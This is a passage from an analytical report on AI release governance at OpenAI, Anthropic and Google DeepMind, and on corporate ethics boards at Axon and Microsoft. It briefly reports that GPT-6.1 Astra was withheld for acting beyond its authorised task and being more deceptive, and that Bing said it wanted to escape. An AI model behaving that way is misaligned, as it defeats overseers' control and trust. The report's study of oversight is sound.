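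The US government also reviewed Astra. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said the process was voluntary. Under this arrangement, officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but the White House does not plan to publish the terms. Because the review is voluntary, it lets the government warn the company but not veto a release.

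### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between a lazy model, which gives up at the first obstacle, and one that never gives up and may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* added that it was reportedly also more deceptive.

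Management probably made this decision. The company announced it, an employee explained it, and the framework gives release decisions to leadership. Neither news report mentions the committee, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any vote. The committee may still have been involved. It could have privately warned Altman that it would halt the model, prompting him to withdraw it first, which would have been an effective use of its power without leaving a public trace.

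There is no public case of the committee halting a release against management's wishes. In the 2025 interview Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. GPT-6.1 shows that OpenAI's managers will hold back a product when they agree that it falls short. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what happens when they disagree with the directors.

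The decision also covered only public release. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally, and ITPro noted that the recent incidents had come largely from internal evaluations, not from customers. If that pattern holds, a committee that reviewed only launches would miss much of the danger. The agreements let the committee oversee safety practices across OpenAI, so it need not limit itself to launches.

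### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once used their greatest formal power against management. In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote on its directors, so nobody had the legal right to overrule the board.

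Altman returned as chief executive within five days of the board dismissing him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Under the deal for Altman's return, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his and later joined the Safety and Security Committee. Altman regained a seat on the board in March 2024.

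The directors had formal power, meaning the right to make a decision that others must treat as valid. WilmerHale, a law firm that later reviewed the episode for the new board, found that they had acted within their discretion. Effective power depends on whether people carry the decision out. OpenAI's most valuable assets were its employees, who could all leave for jobs Microsoft had offered them, and many stood to lose money if a planned sale of their shares fell through. The directors could therefore remove Altman but had no way to keep the company together without him.

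Altman's dismissal is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI decides on releases. WilmerHale concluded that product safety concerns had not caused it, and no model was awaiting approval at the time. A more relevant example is Toner's later statement that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. The directors could still have dismissed Altman, but they had no chance to ask him to delay the release. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings should make it less likely that directors learn of a release this way again.

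Employees would also lose much less from a halt than from a dismissal. They would keep their leader, their jobs and most of the value of their shares, and OpenAI's delays in August and September 2026 brought no revolt. The risk is greater if the committee stops a model that Altman wants to release and that the company needs for its revenue. He could argue publicly that the directors were wrong, and investors would have good reason to back him. The attorneys general could defend the committee's right to make the decision, which is more help than the directors had in 2023, but they could not convince several thousand employees that the decision was right.

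That would require the committee to explain itself, which confidentiality makes difficult. In 2023, the directors gave their staff a short statement and almost no evidence. People who had worked with Altman for years had to choose between him and an accusation they could not check.

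## Who decides on a release at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's catastrophic risks are low enough for release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for release relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on councils of senior staff, but its published rules don't specify which council makes the final decision.

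Anthropic's rules are in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Like OpenAI's framework, it covers only the worst risks, including chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic deals with lesser harms, such as a medical model's dosing fault, through its usage policy and other work.

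### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power on paper than Microsoft's responsible AI chief or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, checks that major contracts fit the policy, and makes judgment calls on what the policy means. The officer also oversees how Anthropic carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.

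The main document in the process is the Risk Report, which sets out what Anthropic's models can do, what could go wrong, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
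3. The chief executive and the officer read the report with the comments. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.
5. Anthropic publishes a version with some passages removed.

Read plainly, the third step requires both people to agree, so the officer could block a release that Amodei wanted. But the policy has no rule for resolving a deadlock or for who appoints or dismisses the officer. The veto would be a much weaker check on Amodei if he could replace the officer.

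Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024. As a founder, he is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but he also stands to gain a great deal of money if Anthropic succeeds. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists him with about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, which may include some stock options. An officer with no shares would have less reason to favour a release, but would probably also find it harder to refuse one.

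The policy has some protection against an officer who breaks the rules. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The timing of the reports creates a larger gap. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each release. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Anthropic's employees could therefore work with such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it.

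Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that takes place before internal use begins. If Anthropic deployed a risky model internally between reports, the next report must also explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This requirement is a useful discipline for the next decision, but it can't undo the one already made.

### When the directors and the trust must approve

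Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could do the work of a rare weapons specialist, so a well-funded team could develop a new pathogen without recruiting one. Anthropic has safeguards but can't show that they would stop a determined government. A competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might then argue that withholding its model would hardly make the world safer.

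The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, explain any benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

It makes sense to require more signatures here, because any company in a race can make the same argument for almost any release. Two competitors can each point to the other and both go ahead. Executives who believe their company is more responsible than its competitors are also likely to find the argument persuasive, and outsiders are better placed to doubt it.

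However, the officer, not the board or the trust, makes judgment calls on interpretation, including whether the argument plays a "major" role. The officer also approves the report. The officer and the chief executive could in good faith regard the competitor's model as a minor consideration and proceed on their own authority. They would have some trouble hiding that it was a major one, since at least 200 employees receive the full report and the directors and trustees read it afterwards.

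The approval rule also applies to Risk Reports. The policy does not make clear whether the board and the trust must approve the separate analysis of a model released between reports, which matters for a company that releases models more often than it writes reports.

In April 2026, according to Anthropic's history of the policy, version 3.2 also let the trust ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, gave it approval over the choice of reviewers, and made regular briefings compulsory. An outside reviewer receives a nearly complete copy of the report and publishes an opinion of it, but cannot stop a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so a reviewer's objection could arrive after customers have started using the model. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the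 board and the trust look at the report, and may later require this.

Unlike OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei cannot change Anthropic's policy alone. He and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees have no vote on these changes, so the directors could remove the trust's right to approve a Risk Report after only asking for its opinion. The trustees could respond only through their power over the directors.

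### What the trust can do with one share

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's 2023 design. The trust has five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed their role so that they would have no financial interest in the company. It also created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds and which lets it elect and remove directors. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise as Anthropic reached certain dates and raised certain amounts of money.

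The trust now has the right to elect a majority. On a board of seven, that means at least four directors. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus keeps this arrangement while adding a second special class for the founders. Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe how the main classes divide the power:

- Class T is a single share that belongs to the trust. It elects and removes a majority of the directors, earns no money and generally has no vote on anything else.
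- Class F is also a single share that earns no money. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, where each continuing founder has one vote. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class A is what the public can buy. Each share has one vote, and all of them together have the other 49.9%.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, and its rights over directors do not let it halt a release. If the directors refused to stop a release that the trustees thought was reckless, the trustees would have to replace some directors and wait for the new board to overrule the chief executive. Because a company can release a model in an afternoon, the trust is much better suited to changing how Anthropic behaves over several years than to stopping one launch. Directors still have a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously,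 because the trustees can remove them. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership, which fairly describes the trust's usual role in a release.

Investors may also be able to change the trust. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share was to rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages at the time. If the supermajority rule survives the sale of shares and counts all the general votes, the founders' 50.1% would let them block any such change, though they would need the support of many outside investors to make one themselves.

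The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing, says that once most of the founders and their special stock have gone, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, a structure that companies have used to slow down hostile takeovers. If the trust's stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Like OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh that purpose and the people its conduct affects alongside the stockholders' financial interests. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they were not told.

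The trust is meant to keep Anthropic's directors independent of commercial pressure. But because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. She chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister.

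Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention this committee, so the committee has no stated part in approving a Risk Report. The full board could give it the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee already has.

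### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment would have settled some release decisions in advance, because an adviser who wanted to delay a release would only have had to show that the model had reached the level and the protections were missing.

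The promise was somewhat flexible even before Anthropic replaced it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, required the company to act promptly if it found that a model needed stronger protections that weren't ready. It had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime, which left room for measures short of a full stop.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and states that the company can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. A board member wrote that Anthropic would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

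Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company stopped while careless competitors continued, those competitors would determine the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

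Anthropic also had trouble measuring whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold works poorly if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, and the company may be tempted to keep finding that it hasn't.

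thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's detailed criticism, objects that many people made important decisions in reliance on the earlier promises. Because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, he regards the new document as a plan of action that depends on trusting the company. He also passes on an argument that difficulty in measuring a model's capabilities is itself a bad sign, since a company that can't tell whether it has reached a danger point has more reason to be careful. He still counts the points at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each object as among the parts that matter most.

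The competition argument is strongest against stopping indefinitely. It is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, which would cost a leading company part of its advantage but not its place in the field. Anthropic could have kept a promise of short, fixed delays while dropping the open-ended one. It kept two narrower commitments instead, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

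- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic must match their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

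Both conditions depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic often won't know, as it acknowledges in the policy. If a competitor is close behind and its safety work is poor or secret, neither commitment applies. That is probably when Anthropic would find it hardest to delay voluntarily. Anthropic does state in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. Version 3.1 spelled out this freedom in April.

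### Who ordered the delays of November 2026?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic was slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

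The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had happened had prompted the delay. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), he also said the delay could last beyond January if the safeguards did not improve enough.

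Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds, which raises the question of whether the policy left him any choice. The threshold for automated AI research can be reached in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could observe or expect AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, if better chips and methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective, which is two years' progress in one.

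Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to the prospectus, filed on November 10, in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

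The difference affects what Anthropic has to do, because its commitments to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold. One of them also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, and the November 10 finding could suggest that such a model is close. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It would be just as hard to show that all the relevant competitors had strong protections, so the delay looks voluntary.

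Amodei had the authority to make that decision. The policy lets the chief executive and the officer decide on development and deployment, and it doesn't require the directors or trustees to vote on slowing down. The directors may well have discussed the decision beforehand, particularly as the company was preparing to sell shares, and they could have overruled him. That would have been strange, because the trust elects most of them to protect the mission.

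The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will voluntarily accept a real commercial cost, but much weaker evidence that an adviser could impose one. The officer, the board and the trust exist to check the person who ordered the delay, and under the policy he could end it with the officer's agreement.

According to the announcement, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop its successors, a rule that could last even if the chief executive changes his mind. The wait gives testers time to find a fault before the model starts influencing the next one, and nobody has to persuade him each time. Its value depends on whether someone can extend it when the tests go badly.

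Amodei also called for laws under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine new frontier models, and regulators could block a commercial release, internal use or training if they found the risk unacceptable. He also proposed giving independent evaluators inside the companies access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's policy currently gives no outsider such a veto.

### Google DeepMind's councils

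Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its safety staff advise within a much larger company that also builds the products its models go into. It has two councils of its own. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published ethical commitments. Google DeepMind has described its chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, under co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful future systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

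Google DeepMind says its Responsibility and Safety Council advises and works with research and product teams on most projects. That wording fits an ethics board whose recommendations a manager may reject. The chairs' seniority probably matters more than the wording, since few product managers would ignore a recommendation from the chief operating officer. But she also helps run the laboratory, so she has strong reason to want its products to succeed.

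Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the councils firmer powers over severe risks. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protections could cause severe harm, for example by substantially helping with a cyberattack. Tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In the February 2025 version, an alert leads to a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The framework lists the two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies.

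If the model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the protections reduce the risk enough. Google DeepMind is supposed to make the model generally available only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. This power of approval is stronger than the power OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

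Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, is an example of the early stage. It passed the alert threshold in tests of its hacking ability but did not reach the critical level. Google DeepMind said it was putting a response plan in place and speeding up its work on protections, because a later version might reach the critical level within months. The company released the model, as its framework allowed. The release is weak evidence of whether a council would refuse a product that Google wanted to sell, since the model had not reached a critical level and nobody had to approve a safety case.

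The framework's weakness is that it is vague about who decides. An "appropriate" body could be any of the three councils or a different body. The 2025 text has no rule for disagreements between them and doesn't specify whether Google's chief executive can overrule a refusal. Google's senior management and the directors of its parent company, Alphabet, have general authority over the laboratory, so a council's refusal would be final only if they chose to respect it. Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust, whose members can change the board without asking the managers they oversee.

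| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal specialists draft the Risk Report; colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it | Safety staff test the model and write a safety case if it reaches a critical level; the Responsibility and Safety Council advises on projects more widely |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role | An "appropriate" governance body, such as either council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council (2025 framework) |
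| Who can override | The board of directors; the trust only indirectly, by replacing directors | No override rule in the 2025 framework; Google's management and Alphabet's directors have general authority |
| What the company publishes | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, separate analyses of significantly more capable models, and a log of changes to the policy | The framework, and documents for individual models that summarise safety tests |

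## What happens when a company ignores its ethics advisers?

When a company ignores its ethics advisers, they can usually do little except object again, tell the public or resign. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, announced a new weapon without consulting its ethics board, and nine members resigned. The same year Microsoft tested a chatbot on users in India without the safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI, and admitted this only in 2024. Neither company appears to have faced any formal penalty.

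### Axon's board and its vote on drones

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018, with outside experts on technology, policing, law and civil liberties. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, became its chair. The board could only advise, and Axon had sometimes rejected its advice. But Friedman told The Markup (2023) that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult the members before announcing a plan for armed drones.

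The board had some successes before 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine members who resigned wrote that their influence had helped keep face recognition out of Axon's products. Axon had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and promoted laws to control licence plate readers. At the board's insistence, it had set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. This is the members' own account, but it is specific, and other organisations also credit them with the decision on face recognition.

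Axon asked its AI ethics board about Taser-equipped drones in 2021 and again in May 2022, and a majority opposed the idea both times, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. Axon proposed a small trial in which selected police departments would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun, so someone who would otherwise have been shot might live. In May the board voted eight to four against it.

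Four members evidently thought the possible lives saved justified a trial. The majority knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so the board also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. It had also begun writing a public report on the proposal and its own deliberations. This was a sensible way to use a weak position, because if the board had only rejected the trial, it would have had no influence over how the police used the drones once Axon overruled it.

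### The announcement of June 2, 2022

Axon did not go ahead with the small trial. Its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, instead announced a far larger project on June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon would station Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. Fortune (2022) reported that a drone could ram an attacker if its Taser failed to stop him. Friedman told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any plan involving schools.

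The board had already rejected the small trial, so it was unlikely to support the plan for schools. The trial would have used a drone in place of a police officer's gun in a confrontation that was already dangerous, whereas the school cameras would watch every pupil all day in case an attack happened. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and nine of its members thought the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings.

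They wrote that none of them had expected the announcement, but also that they had pleaded with Axon beforehand to pull back. Both can be true if Axon told them shortly before making the announcement. In that case, Smith had already made up his mind, so the company informed the board without consulting it.

Smith denied that he was exploiting the shootings. He argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public discussion of school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He had a point, since Axon had no finished product and announcing the idea gave the public time to object before anyone installed the drones.

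Friedman replied, in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that even on its own best timeline Axon could not have produced anything for a couple of years. "Why was it necessary to jump ahead like this?" he asked. It's hard to see a good reason, since a few weeks of consultation would have added very little to two years of development. Smith could then have held his public debate with the board's report available to everyone.

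### The resignations

Axon backed down on Sunday, June 5, and the nine announced their resignations on Monday. Their statement does not give the size of the board, but The Markup, Fortune and Al-Sibai's *Most of Company’s Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones* all put it at twelve, which matches the twelve votes in May.

If the board had twelve members and its membership had not changed since the vote, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the small trial, because only eight had voted against it. That member resigned despite being willing to accept a Taser drone in some circumstances. The nine also wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only". They complained that Axon had rushed ahead with something much worse than the trial and had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

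Axon gave up the drones the day before the board members announced their resignations, so the announcement could not have caused the decision. The members may have told Smith privately that they were about to leave, and that threat may have helped. Public anger probably helped too. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the people who had complained on social media as well as the board members who had taken a stand. EFF was not a neutral judge of the board, since Jennifer Lynch, one of the nine members who resigned, worked there.

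Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before Axon had heard or had a chance to address their technical questions, and said the company would keep seeking diverse perspectives. The complaint is strange because the board had considered Taser drones twice and specified controls for the trial, which had already given Axon two opportunities to hear its questions. Axon had not heard the board's questions about schools because it had not asked for them.

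### What Axon did next

Axon later formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also advisory. Losing most of its earlier ethics board evidently didn't make the company give up drones. By September 2023, when The Markup returned to the story, Axon had bought a maker of military drones, though the purchase doesn't prove that it had revived the school plan.

Face recognition is a better test of how long advice lasts, because Axon had accepted the board's advice on it. In 2019 the board recommended against using the technology on body cameras because it was too flawed and biased, and Axon agreed to hold off. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a limited trial of body cameras with face recognition, in partnership with Axon. *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (Edmonton Police Service, 2025) describes the trial as a test of feasibility.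 The board's advice had held for about six years, though EFF pointed out that Axon had only claimed to pause and had continued to research the technology.

Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, that he was concerned Axon was moving forward without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith answered that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. That distinction matters to an engineer, who may learn that the system doesn't work and abandon it, but much less to a person walking past an officer, because the camera may compare their face with a police database in either case.

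Face recognition has become more accurate since 2019, so a new ethics board might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the old one. That is a reason to ask advisers again before a trial starts, while they can still influence whose faces the cameras look for and what officers do after a match.

In Edmonton the more serious challenge came from Alberta's privacy commissioner, who said that the police had failed to get approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update. The trial was nevertheless still under way in April 2026, when Citizen Lab published the notice *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*. In it, Citizen Lab researcher Kate Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

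### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed powerful models after training and before release, as an ethics board usually would. It dealt with severe risks rather than ethics in general. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government that October, just before an international summit on AI safety. The companies had defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Microsoft said they had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

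Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said publicly that June that Microsoft had bypassed the board (Roose, 2024). In 2022, Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board found out about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

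Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, he said that "after more research" Microsoft had found a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

The evidence for the central allegation is very strong, because the company eventually confirmed it despite having the most reason to deny it. The claim that the board did nothing is weaker, since it comes from Kokotajlo alone. Shaw's mention of later approval could mean that the board examined the test properly and found it acceptable, or that it approved something it could no longer prevent.

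The board's formal status at the time is also unclear. Shaw said a "predecessor" of the board had approved the first product based on GPT-4 in early 2023, although Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. Perhaps the same review had an earlier name. If the companies had only an informal understanding in 2022, Microsoft could say it broke no rule, but Shaw did not make that argument.

Users in Microsoft's test in India met the chatbot's odd behaviour months before it told Roose in February 2023 that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft did not at first disclose the test or what it had learned from it, Semafor noted. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that the early model could give inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s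 unhinged responses*.

If there had been a review before the test, the reviewers would have known that the test was happening and could have asked to see its results before Microsoft launched the chatbot in other countries, though they would not have predicted a declaration of love. Without that review, the board had to rely on complaints from users.

The India test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. WilmerHale, however, found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Both accounts could be true if the directors cared less about the chatbot than about what Altman was telling them. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified in the lawsuit that he had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure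 to work.

Neither company appears to have announced what became of the Deployment Safety Board, or whether its rules changed after the India test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no step for a joint review, and Microsoft's 2026 account describes oversight through its own Responsible AI Council. The joint board may still exist under a private agreement, or the companies may have stopped using it.

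### Google's council, which never gave advice

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed for a different reason. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise on issues such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

Objections began almost at once, many of them to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, over her public positions on transgender people and immigration. Others concerned Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

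Google therefore had no advice from the council to ignore. The public learned nothing new about Google's products from Acquisti's withdrawal, whereas the members who left Axon could cite a vote, a date and a promise the company had broken.

### What resignation achieves, and what it costs

A resignation attracts attention partly because the adviser gives something up. The Axon members who resigned lost what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were making and considering. They had used it to inform the public and legislators about technology that didn't exist yet, which outsiders couldn't easily do. But they kept their main careers, and most of them could still say much the same things from a university or a campaign group.

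Employees can lose far more. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. He believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and told Roose he was prepared to lose them. After a public outcry over these agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back former employees' vested shares and would remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork.

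His willingness to make that sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI, because he was already unusually pessimistic about AI when he decided to leave. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and a colleague who put it at 5% could have seen the same events and stayed.

Resigning also helps only if the adviser can then speak in detail. On the day Kokotajlo and other current and former employees published an open letter about AI companies, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that readers looking for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was about the India test, which Microsoft was still denying. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed to lack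 detail. Microsoft then changed its answer, and the complaint turned out to be correct. Without it, the public would have had only a general claim that OpenAI was reckless and the company's equally general denial.

In 2023, before he resigned, Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more of its effort guarding against risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Advisers have more reason to stay when they still win some arguments, as Axon's ethics board had done over face recognition.

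Resignations also change the balance of opinion among the remaining advisers, which a chief executive who finds the critics tiresome may welcome. If all eight opponents of Axon's trial were among the nine who resigned, then all three remaining members had voted for it. Axon could have asked them about drones again and received a much more favourable answer without pressing anyone to change their mind.

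Even so, the nine were probably right to leave. Their only formal claim on Axon's decisions was the right to be consulted, and a board that accepts one breach of that right has less standing to complain about the next. If they had stayed, Axon might have asked them about Edmonton in 2025, or it might have treated them as it had in 2022 while still pointing to its distinguished ethics board. Members who want to object without leaving can put their dissent in writing, but this works only if the company lets them publish it or somebody powerful reads it.

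Threatening to resign is often more useful than resigning, because a board can resign only once. The threat works best when the company hears it early and believes it. The members of an ethics board could agree at the outset to resign together if the company announces a product in their field without consulting them. The chief executive would then know the consequence of bypassing the board before deciding whether to do it, and the members would not have to work out their response quickly and while angry.

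### Would a duty to consult have helped?

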